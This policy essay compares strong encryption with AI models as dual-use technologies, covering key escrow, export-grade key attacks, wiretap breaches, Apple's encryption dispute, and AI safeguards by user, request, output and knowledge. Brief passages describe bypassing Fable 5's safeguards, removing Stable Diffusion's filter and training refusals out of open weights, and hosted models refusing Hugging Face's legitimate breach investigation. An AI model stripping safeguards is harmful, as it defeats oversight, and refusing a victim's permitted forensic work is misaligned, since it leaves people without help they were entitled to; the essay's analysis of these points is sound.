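# Can harm be separated from benefit? Strong encryption and AI models compared

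## The question, and what it means to separate harm from benefit

Encryption software and artificial intelligence (AI) models are both dual-use technologies, meaning that people can use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. Strong encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and the messages of dissidents. It protects drug dealers just as well, because the software performs the same calculation for every user. AI models seem different, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can answer a chemistry student's question about reaction rates and refuse someone who wants instructions for a bomb. If that difference is real, governments and developers can hope to keep most of the benefit of AI with much less of the harm, which decades of argument have not achieved for encryption.

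That example makes harm and benefit look easier to separate in AI than they are. The student and the bomb-maker may need the same paragraph of chemistry, and the company may not know which of them is asking. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, people can use it without going through the company, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens such models to encryption rather than to uranium centrifuges. Testing the contrast between encryption and AI requires terms from both fields and a way to measure what a separation achieves.

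### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret value, in modern systems a very long number, that determines how the message is scrambled. A toy cipher could move every letter forward in the alphabet by the number of places given by the key, so that a key of 3 turns CAB into FDE. An eavesdropper can try all 25 keys in a few minutes. The Advanced Encryption Standard, a US government cipher used around the world, allows at least 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion, which is too many for anyone, including the police, to try.

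Whether a provider can separate harmful messages from harmless ones depends on who holds the keys. An ordinary email company holds the keys to its customers' mail and can read it or hand it to a court. In end-to-end encryption, only the people communicating hold the keys, so the provider cannot read the messages or sort the dealer's from the dissident's.

In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption out of the wrong hands in two ways. It used export controls to stop firms such as Microsoft and Netscape from building strong cryptography into web browsers. It also pressed for exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's consent. It first proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government master key, and then key escrow, which lodges a copy of each key with a third party. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson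 and colleagues, 2015) recounts how both efforts failed. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1996 that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Governments gave up on key escrow in 2000, under pressure from industry and the European Union. The United States relaxed its export controls the same year, after federal courts had ruled them unconstitutional. The FBI's 1992 warning that within three years it would be able to understand at most 40% of its wiretaps did not come true. Most of the 2015 group had already studied escrow in 1997, and they objected on technical grounds that a permanent way in for the police is also a target for thieves and foreign spies.

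### Models and weights

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and together they determine what the model does. In training, software runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Because a model learns chemistry through training and not from code that engineers write, an engineer can't remove its knowledge of nerve agents by deleting a line of code.

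Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology images. Developers use similar methods for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but does not remove its underlying ability.

Most people use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and are accessed over the internet. The provider can inspect and log each request, refuse to answer, and close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model on July 27, 2026. Users of such a model can keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt the model to languages or tasks that its developer ignored. They can also remove its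 safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many of these releases leave out the training data and code needed to rebuild the model.

### Three quantities

A technology is separable if someone can reduce its harmful use without losing a similar share of its useful use. Three quantities make this precise. Let H₀ be the harmful capability that the technology offers without a safeguard, and H what is left with the safeguard in place. The share of harmful capability removed is

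s = 1 − H/H₀.

Let B₀ and B be the useful capability before and after. The share kept is

u = B/B₀.

The third quantity, c, is the cost to an adversary of undoing the split, in money, skill or time.

H should count only uplift, the help a tool gives an attacker beyond what the attacker could already get elsewhere. In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, a hosted model from the US developer Anthropic. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave weaker models the same tasks, every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, so the bypass had given an attacker almost nothing new. If an equally capable model becomes free to download, malicious users can use it instead, as *Self-Destructing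 Models* (2022) points out, and a safeguard on the guarded model then removes little uplift.

The numbers below are invented. They describe five safeguards for a hypothetical model that does nothing but chemistry.

| Safeguard | s | u | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | 1.00 | 0.00 | Very high |
| Block half of all requests at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | Seconds: ask again |
| Refuse anything about toxic or reactive substances | 0.95 | 0.20 | Months of expert work |
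| Block only requests specific to weapons | 0.90 | 0.97 | Months of expert work |
| The same narrow block, in a file the user can delete | 0.90 | 0.97 | Minutes |

Blocking half of all requests at random removes half the harm and half the benefit, so it doesn't separate them. Random blocking falls on the line s = 1 − u, and a safeguard has to be well above that line to count as separating harm from benefit. Switching the model off is also on the line, because it blocks all the harm (s = 1) but keeps none of the benefit (u = 0). The broad refusal is only just above the line, and it gives up four-fifths of the useful chemistry.

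The last two rows have the same s and u, but only the block in the first of them does much good. Suppose that 90% of the expected harm would come from people willing to spend a few minutes deleting a file. The block then works only against the other 10%, so it cuts total harm by 0.90 × 0.10, or 9%. Something similar happened with early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, where users could disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

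That example comes from *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), the closest published work to this scheme. Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, and they propose a "Targetedness Ratio" to compare the two effects. Their formula corresponds to s/(1 − u), although their verbal definition inverts the fraction. They multiply this ratio by a "Value Ratio", the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the uses. If the product is above 1, the safeguard prevents more harm than the benefit it blocks. For the narrow block in the table, s/(1 − u) is 0.90/0.03, or 30; for the broad refusal it is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If misuse does a tenth as much harm as use does good, the narrow block is worth having (30 × 0.1 = 3) and the broad refusal is not (0.12). If misuse could do ten times as much harm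 as use does good, even the broad refusal is worth having (about 12), so a safeguard that separates harm from benefit poorly can still be the right policy when the danger is great enough. Anderljung and Hazell discuss circumvention at length, but their formula has no term for it, which is why the scheme here includes a separate c.

Researchers rarely measure any of the three directly. They report stand-ins: the proportion of harmful test requests that a filter blocks, exam scores before and after an intervention, or the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a lost skill. Any of these numbers can be high even when s is low.

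### Four places to cut

A safeguard can be based on who the user is, what the user requests, what the model outputs, or what knowledge the model contains.

Cutting by user means vetting people. It is part of structured access, the practice of letting people use a model under controls on who they are, what they do and what they receive. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, was for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. That cut relied on knowing the partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered a cut by nationality, barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time,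 so it suspended both models for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The suspension moved the case from a cut by user to the first row of the table, where it stayed until the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30.

Classifiers cut by request. They are separate systems that check requests, outputs or internal activity and block what looks dangerous. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so s went up and u went down. The 99% figure covers only that technique and is not an estimate of s for cyberattacks in general. As for c, Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend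 access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to such bypasses is probably out of reach for any provider at present. It says it aims to keep them narrow or make them very expensive to find.

A model's output is sometimes easier to judge than the user's request. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that penalises toxicity, and set it to reward toxicity instead. Running on an old laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that the provider of a hosted version could withhold any compound above a set toxicity and run an approval process for scientists who need such results to develop countermeasures. The provider could apply this filter without guessing users' intentions, because a molecule's toxicity does not depend on who requests it.

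The remaining option is to limit what the model knows, either by data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data, or by unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning than safeguards added after training did. This gain in c matters most when the adversary holds the weights. But limiting knowledge also lowers u. In an example from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), a model that knows no virology may frustrate a bioterrorist, and it is also less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease.

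Separating harm from benefit can fail at one of these places and work at another. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of the question "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" A criminal and a security tester would ask it in the same words, and the same answer would be good for both. Filtering requests or outputs cannot tell the two apart, but checking the user might. With images, separation can fail at the request but work at the output. A prompt for a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid contains no violent words, but the finished image is plainly violent.

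Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into the first kind of failure in July 2026. It was investigating a break-in to its own servers, and the hosted commercial models it tried refused to process the attackers' commands and code. It finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. *America Should Out-Open China* (Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper, 2026), written for the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, gives this account and uses it to argue for open models. The episode supports a narrower point at least as well, which is that the safeguards judged the request, and only a check on the user could have distinguished the victim from the attackers.

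End-to-end encryption offers far fewer ways to separate harmful from beneficial use than AI models do. The provider can't read the messages it carries, so it can't check requests or outputs, and a cipher contains no knowledge to remove. The remaining option is to treat users differently, as both American policies of the 1990s did. Export controls distinguished users by nationality, and key escrow by whether they were subject to a warrant.

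### Inseparable in principle, or separable at a high price

People who say a technology's harm can't be separated from its benefit may mean either of two things. The stronger claim is that no safeguard can get above the line s = 1 − u, because the harmful act and the useful act are the same. The weaker claim is that a safeguard could get above the line, but the lost benefit, the expense or the new risks to bystanders would outweigh the gain. Better engineering can reduce these drawbacks, but it can't help if the harmful and useful acts are the same.

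The encryption debate often confuses the two. Key escrow is logically possible, since police with a warrant and an escrowed key could read the dealer's messages and leave everyone else's alone. Abelson and colleagues call such proposals "unworkable in practice", and their 1997 study found that systems with this kind of access would be less secure, more expensive and much more complex than systems without it. These are claims about severe drawbacks, but how severe is hard to say. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) found that the added security risk is difficult to quantify, and that one can only speculate about what fraction of criminals would switch to unbreakable products outside the rules. The added risk affects u, because security is the benefit that honest users get from encryption. The fraction of criminals who switch determines how much of s would remain.

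With AI, the answer depends on how much the provider knows. A filter that has only the words of the question about hacking a network cannot, even in principle, separate harm from benefit. A provider that has confirmed who is asking and that they have permission to test the network can, but this requires some loss of privacy, among other sacrifices. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5, so that it could study and block bypasses, and acknowledged that this was a real disadvantage with customers. An open-weight developer cannot use this approach, because it never learns who the users are or what they ask. It can use refusal training to build a check on requests into the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the check out. Of the four options, only cutting by knowledge works without a provider monitoring use, and its value then depends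 on how hard it is for an adversary to teach the model what it never learned.

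## Why strong encryption protects criminals along with everyone else

Following one message through a messaging app shows why encryption software works the same way for every user. The numbers in this example are far too small to be secure.

### One message, step by step

Ana wants to send Ben the word "HI". Her phone first has to agree on a key with his, over a network where anyone might be listening. Both phones start from two public numbers, here 23 and 5. Ana's phone picks a secret number at random, say 6. It raises 5 to the power 6, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, which is 8. Ben's phone picks 15, does the same and sends back 19. Ana's phone then raises 19 to the power 6, Ben's raises 8 to the power 15, and each divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Both get 2, which is their shared key.

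An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not 6, 15 or 2. She could find the secrets by trial and error with numbers this small, but no publicly known method would let her do so on today's computers with numbers as large as those in real apps. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this exchange in 1976, and Diffie later co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*.

Next, Ana's phone writes the message as bits. The letter H is 01001000. The software uses the key to generate a long stream of random-looking bits and flips each bit of the message wherever the stream has a 1. If the stream begins 10110101, H becomes 11111101. Ben's phone generates the same stream, flips the same bits back and recovers the H.

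The calculation uses public numbers, random numbers and the bits of the message, none of which shows who Ana is or whether "HI" is a greeting or the signal for a robbery. An engineer could add a field for the sender's purpose, but the sender's phone would fill it in, and a robber would lie or use an app without the field. A check on the message's meaning would have to run on the phone before encryption, as some later proposals for police access would require. Even that check fails if Ana first scrambles her text with a second program, because the app will encrypt gibberish just as it encrypts English.

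### Weak keys are weak for everyone

An eavesdropper who can't work out the key can still try every possible one. The table shows how long a full search takes at a billion guesses a second. On average, the eavesdropper finds the right key halfway through.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all | Where people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes | Software for export from the US, 1990s |
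| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years | Data Encryption Standard, 1970s onwards |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years | Clipper Chip |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years | Advanced Encryption Standard |

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of searching for it. A thousand computers, each testing a billion keys per second, could try every 40-bit key in about a second, but trying every 128-bit key would take them several hundred million times the age of the universe. These times depend on the length of the key and the speed of the computers, so a warrant does not shorten them, and they are the same for a detective, a thief and a foreign spy with the same equipment. The estimates hold only if guessing is the best available attack. Nobody has proved that for the Advanced Encryption Standard, but cryptographers trust it because they have attacked it in public for more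 than two decades without finding a practical shortcut.

American export rules in the 1990s generally limited software for foreign customers to 40-bit keys. The usual limit was 512 bits for RSA, a method of exchanging keys that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. RSA keys have to be longer because factoring a number is much quicker than trying every possible key of the same length. For a while the limits separated people by wealth, since an intelligence agency with large computers could read the traffic but a petty thief could not. That gap closed quickly. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found the 40-bit key to a Netscape browser session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few bigger machines.

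Many web servers still supported the weak keys after the rules ended, so that old software could connect. In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". An attacker between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server sent one, and several major browsers accepted it because of a bug. Factoring the key's 512-bit number took about seven hours on rented cloud computers and cost around $100. About 37% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack.

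Two months later another group disclosed Logjam, which exploited a flaw in the web's encryption protocol itself and did not depend on a browser bug. It attacked the exchange that Ana and Ben used, with a 512-bit number in place of 23. Most of the work in breaking that exchange depends only on this public number, so it can be reused for every conversation that shares the number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of preparation for that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. This exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular websites that offered encryption.

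The victims of both attacks included Americans with modern browsers, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken. That July, Abelson and colleagues explained that the old keys had lasted because website operators don't like to drop an outdated protocol if it means losing even a few percent of their customers.

### A spare key for the government

Key escrow, unlike the export rules, leaves the cipher strong. The first serious attempt at it was the Clipper Chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. Its "master key" was a collection of keys, one for each chip, and two federal agencies would each hold half of every key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block along with the encrypted speech. The block contained the chip's serial number, the key for that call encrypted under the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip used the checksum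 to confirm that the block was genuine, and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, get the two halves of that chip's key from the agencies and use them to decrypt the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the escrow. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 40 minutes on average on Blaze's test equipment. The receiving chip then worked normally, but the block held random bits where the police expected a key.

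Blaze's attack showed that a criminal could use the government's strong cipher and block the government's access, while the keys of everyone who followed the rules stayed on file. It didn't expose anyone's calls. In the terms of the previous section, c was less than an hour of computing. A longer checksum would have fixed the flaw, so it was a design error and didn't prove that escrow is impossible. But no checksum could have stopped users from encrypting their words with other software before the chip received them.

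### The case against exceptional access

By 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, were asking for access again. Comey said the FBI wanted a "front door", built in from the start and governed by court orders, because adding one later would be less secure. Neither government published a technical design, so Abelson and colleagues examined the most natural one. In that design, the app encrypts each message's key twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent, and sends both copies with the message. They raised three main objections, based on different kinds of evidence.

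The first objection concerns forward secrecy, which means making a new key for each conversation and deleting it afterwards. Once Ana's and Ben's phones have erased 6, 15 and 2, a thief who recorded the traffic and steals both phones a month later can't reconstruct the key. An escrow agent has to keep its key so that the police can use it on old messages, and anyone who steals that key can open everything sent under it. This objection rests almost entirely on logic, since any key that will open today's message next year will open it for whoever holds the key then. Engineers can limit the damage by replacing the escrow key every month and destroying the old one, but then the police lose access to the older messages too. Abelson and colleagues point out that giving the police access to a year of data puts that whole year of data at risk.

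Modern apps use the same temporary key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An escrow agent with a copy of that key could therefore forge messages from Ana as well as read them, and so could a thief who stole the copy. Using separate keys for the two jobs would avoid this, but it would require twice the computation and create more opportunities for mistakes.

The group based its second objection, complexity, on engineering judgement. Access features would have to work across products from hundreds of thousands of developers, and mostly in secret, which would make them hard to test. At the time of the group's 1997 study, every openly proposed escrow design had major flaws. The 2015 paper also cites Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software behind about two-thirds of websites. A programmer had omitted one elementary check, which left 17% of all websites vulnerable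 to data theft for two years. Heartbleed is good evidence that encryption software is hard to write, but it had nothing to do with police access, so it does not show how much harder escrow would make the task.

The third objection is that escrow creates a more concentrated target. An attacker who wants a million people's messages must now break into a million phones, but with escrow might need only one key. Engineers would normally keep such a key offline or split it among several holders, but both precautions are impractical when the police want fast access at all hours for thousands of agencies. Mathematically, a stolen escrow key opens every message it covers. Whether anyone would manage to steal it depends on the institutions involved, and Abelson and colleagues give no probability. They acknowledge that many companies already keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, but they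 expect the practice to scale badly from one firm to the whole world. They also ask who would hold the keys, since German firms might not accept an American agent, and messages between the United States and China might need an agent in each country.

The group says the real challenge is engineering, not the mathematics of ciphers. The history of wiretapping can help show how well institutions guard this kind of access.

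### The record of built-in wiretaps

Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required American telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. European standards followed the same model. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretap functions of a Vodafone switch in Greece to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister. At Telecom Italia the culprits seem to have been insiders, who enabled taps on 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

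Tests on American equipment suggest that such cases reflect more than a few careless companies. Landau (2024), in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) found security problems in every wiretap-ready switch that manufacturers submitted to it. When she asked the Federal Communications Commission in 2011 whether its oversight included working out how an attacker might abuse the switches, she found that its staff had never considered the question.

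In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. According to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024), the intruders may have spent months inside the systems that handle court-approved wiretaps. On November 13 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this, saying that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A list of wiretap targets would show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the Americans have found and which they have missed.

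Landau, who also co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, thinks the wiretap law "almost certainly" caused the breach. She argues that the law made wiretap orders easier to steal by gathering them in central databases, automating the process and letting companies deliver intercepted calls over the internet. Blaze told Congress in April 2025 that something like Salt Typhoon "was inevitable" (The Washington Times, 2025).

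The public evidence is thinner than those statements suggest. When the Congressional Research Service published *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), the government had not disclosed how the hackers got in, and the report says only that they "may have targeted" the wiretap systems. Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information, not only the surveillance programs. The networks also had other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), which puts the number of providers breached at nine or more, describes a June 2022 report to CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks. CISA kept that report from the public for four years. The intruders fairly clearly obtained wiretap information, but it is much less clear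 that they came in through the wiretap equipment or would have failed without it.

The first of those findings is enough to support the objection about concentrated targets, but so does a later breach at the FBI, which would be an obvious candidate to hold escrow keys. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, and later classed it as a "major incident". The intruders, whom investigators suspect of links to China, probably learned the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026).

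None of these systems held escrow keys. Ordinary phone calls have no end-to-end encryption, so an intruder in a phone network can hear them but gets only scrambled bits from an encrypted app. After Salt Typhoon, the FBI itself recommended encrypted messaging apps, a recommendation that Lawfare discussed in a podcast with Landau.

### Apple and the British government

The main current dispute over exceptional access is about Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud storage. By default, Apple holds the keys to customers' backups and photos and can open them when a court requires it. If a customer turns the setting on, the keys to most of this data exist only on the customer's own devices. In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to keep the ability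 to help investigators. The first notice reportedly covered users anywhere in the world.

Apple refused to build a way in and instead withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain. Hougen's *Apple Removes Advanced Data Protection for UK Users* reports that new users lost the option on February 21, 2025. Apple lists ten kinds of data that British customers can no longer protect with end-to-end encryption, including backups, photos and notes. Another 15 kinds, such as passwords and health records, are still end-to-end encrypted, as are iMessage and FaceTime. Apple can't switch the setting off remotely for people who already use it, because it doesn't have their keys, so they will have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts.

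The withdrawal denied the protection to every new user in the country, whether or not they were suspected of a crime, much as switching off the hypothetical chemistry model would cut off every chemist. The loss is smaller than in that example because British customers still have the default protection that many iCloud users elsewhere choose to keep. But they are now more exposed to anyone who breaks into Apple's systems or misuses its keys, and a backup can contain messages that the sender and recipient believed nobody else could read.

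Britain has since dropped its first demand, after pressure from Washington, and issued a second that covered only British users, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. Privacy International, a party to the case, points out in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that it is unclear whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anybody in the country. To limit access by nationality, the company has to find out who its users are, a practical difficulty that the US government's order on Anthropic's models also raised.

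Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026. On November 19 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, confirmed that the notice exists and rejected the government's claim that admitting this would damage national security. Martin (2026) stresses in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful. Both sides are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents stay secret until then. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found that new British users still could not turn the feature on as of November 21. Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

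### What the police lose

The British government has a strong argument. A judge can authorise the police to search a suspect's home, car or parcels, and a spokesperson told Martin that the online world should be no different. Police could never be sure of finding evidence in a house, but they could at least enter and search it. With end-to-end encryption, they may get nothing readable even with a valid warrant, including in terrorism or child abuse cases where the messages are the main evidence. The spokesperson also said that the notice only requires Apple to keep providing help it has given for years.

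Nobody has a good count of the investigations that fail because of encryption. The best-known attempt came from the FBI, which said that in fiscal year 2017 it had been unable to open 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search. In May 2018 it admitted that a programming error had inflated the figure, and the Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even a correct count of locked devices would not show how many cases were lost, because prosecutors can win some of those cases with other evidence, and the count leaves out intercepted messages that agents could not read.

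Opponents of exceptional access reply that this other evidence has grown enormously. Abelson and colleagues say that the police had far better surveillance capabilities in 2015 than in the early 1990s, when the FBI predicted that encryption would blind it. Phones now record locations and contacts that no detective could have obtained in 1990. Apple holds the keys to iCloud mail, contacts and calendars even for customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection. Investigators can also break into individual devices. In 2016, after Apple refused to help, the FBI paid outside specialists to open the iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino shooting. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had doubted that such hacking could replace built-in access, told Lawfare that hacking had proved more robust than he expected.

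This reply answers the prediction that the police would go blind, but it is less persuasive about particular crimes. Having plenty of location data on other suspects doesn't help when the only record of an abuser's conduct is in messages the police can't open. Exceptional access would help in those cases only if the criminals stayed with the services that provide it. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not all switch once a scheme became known. People often keep using convenient apps against their own interest, so the officials may be right about most offenders. But the offenders who plan most carefully have the strongest reason to switch, and they can get free software with 128-bit keys.

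## Proposals to give police access to encrypted data without weakening it for others

*Keys Under Doormats* examined one kind of exceptional access, in which an escrow agent holds keys that can decrypt everyone's messages. Cryptographers and officials have since proposed designs meant to avoid the weaknesses of that approach. Some work only on a phone that the police have seized. Others make every decryption expensive, secretly add a listener to a chosen conversation, or check content before the phone encrypts it. If one of these designs succeeded, the harm of strong encryption could be separated from its benefit.

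The prospects of these proposals depend largely on whether the data is at rest (stored on a device) or in motion (crossing a network). A working group of academics and people with police or intelligence experience, convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew this distinction in 2019. Its members thought access to seized phones deserved more discussion, but they found no reasonably promising approach to data in motion. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, gives two reasons why messages are harder. Messaging apps delete the key to each session, so there may be nothing left for the police to recover. Police also want to intercept messages remotely, so a design can't limit abuse by requiring them to physically hold the phone.

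### Keys that work only on a seized phone

Ray Ozzie, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, published slides in 2018 for a design called CLEAR. A modern phone encrypts its storage with a key that stays on the phone. CLEAR would keep a second copy of that key on the phone, encrypted with the manufacturer's public key so that only the manufacturer, which holds the matching private key, could decrypt it. Police with a court order would make the phone display the encrypted copy, then send that copy to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it and return the phone's key. The phone would then unlock and permanently block any change to its memory. This would preserve the evidence but also make the phone unusable, so it would be hard to search a phone secretly and hand it back.

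A thief who stole the manufacturer's private key could open any phone the company had made, but would have to get hold of each phone first. This is an improvement on the 2015 design, in which a thief with a stolen escrow key could open recorded messages from anywhere.

Attackers could exploit a flaw in CLEAR without stealing a key. *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018), a blog post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, recounts that Eran Tromer found the flaw at the meeting where Ozzie presented the design. Suppose a gang steals an executive's phone and copies the code it displays. The gang programs a second phone to show the same code and lets the police seize that one. The police send the code to the manufacturer and type the reply into the fake phone, which transmits it to the gang. The gang can now open the executive's phone, even though the police and the manufacturer followed every rule.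 Designers might fix this by making a phone prove its identity, but nobody had developed this fix into a full protocol.

In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed more safeguards against abuse. In his design, the phone stores the owner's passcode in a component that its software can write to but not read. The component releases the passcode only after someone has had physical possession of the phone for an extended period, and only with the manufacturer's authorisation. A jealous partner or a border guard who has the phone for an hour therefore can't get the passcode. The phone also displays a notice when it starts up, so the owner can learn of the attempt.

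Both designs require the manufacturer to guard a very valuable secret. Savage points out that manufacturers already guard the key that certifies software updates, which a thief could use to pass off malicious software as genuine. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replies that a company uses its update key perhaps once a month, whereas police requests would arrive all day and more employees would need access. The FBI alone would have made four to eight requests every working day if it had sent in the 1,000 to 2,000 locked phones it probably had in 2017. The National Academies add that a stolen unlocking key opens a phone at once, while a stolen update key only gives the thief a chance to begin an attack.

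Savage would log each use and require several employees to approve it. Mayank Varia, a cryptographer at Boston University, suggests handling requests in batches, as often as the company issues updates. Monteiro thinks this weakens Green's objection. But batching would make the police wait for weeks, which they could accept in a fraud case but not in a kidnapping.

Other designs rely on public records of police access. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) describes a system in which every use by police would create a public log entry. Each entry would cover one device, so anyone could count the interceptions, and an oversight board would check that each had a genuine warrant. ARLEAS, a design for encrypted messages, also requires proof of a public record before a message can be decrypted. A log would expose mass surveillance where courts and newspapers are free to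 act on it, but would do much less where the government controls them.

*Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies’ Framework* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018) points out that CLEAR also has that problem. If the United States required such access, other countries would almost certainly demand it too, and many would want unlocking centres on their own soil. The paper also notes that a suspect could defeat CLEAR by downloading an app that adds another layer of encryption.

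### Making every decryption expensive

Charles Wright and Varia tried to prevent mass surveillance by making the key to each message expensive to recover. Their 2018 paper *Crypto Crumple Zones* is named after the parts of a car that collapse in a crash to protect the passengers. Their software would build a puzzle into the temporary key for each message. Anyone could recover the key by solving the puzzle, but this would take an enormous amount of computing. The design needs no escrow agent, so there is no master key to steal.

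An agency would first have to spend between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars solving a "gatekeeper" puzzle, then between $1,000 and $1 million for each key it wanted to recover. At $10,000 a message, reading 50 messages from one suspect would cost $500,000 on top of the gatekeeper puzzle. Reading one message from each of a million people would cost $10 billion.

An abuser would therefore need only a great deal of money. Monteiro notes that the design does not check for a warrant and leaves no public record of a decryption. A wealthy dictatorship could read a dissident's messages, while a town's police force with a valid warrant could not afford to read a murderer's. The 40-bit export keys of the 1990s also limited decryption to those with enough money, but not for long. Varia told Route Fifty, in *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018), that the gatekeeper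 puzzle would need replacing every year or two to remain expensive enough to solve. Replacing it would protect only new messages, because any message a spy had already recorded would keep its old puzzle, which gets cheaper to solve every year.

### A silent extra participant

*Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018) proposed leaving the cipher alone and changing who receives the key. When Ana writes to Ben, her phone usually asks the provider's server for Ben's public key and has to trust the answer. In a group chat, the server also tells her phone who the members are. A provider could add a police officer's key to that list and have the app hide the new member. Levy and Robinson, the GCHQ officials who expected many criminals to stay with convenient apps, compared this to the "virtual crocodile clips" that police already use to tap ordinary calls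 (quoted in MacRumors, 2019).

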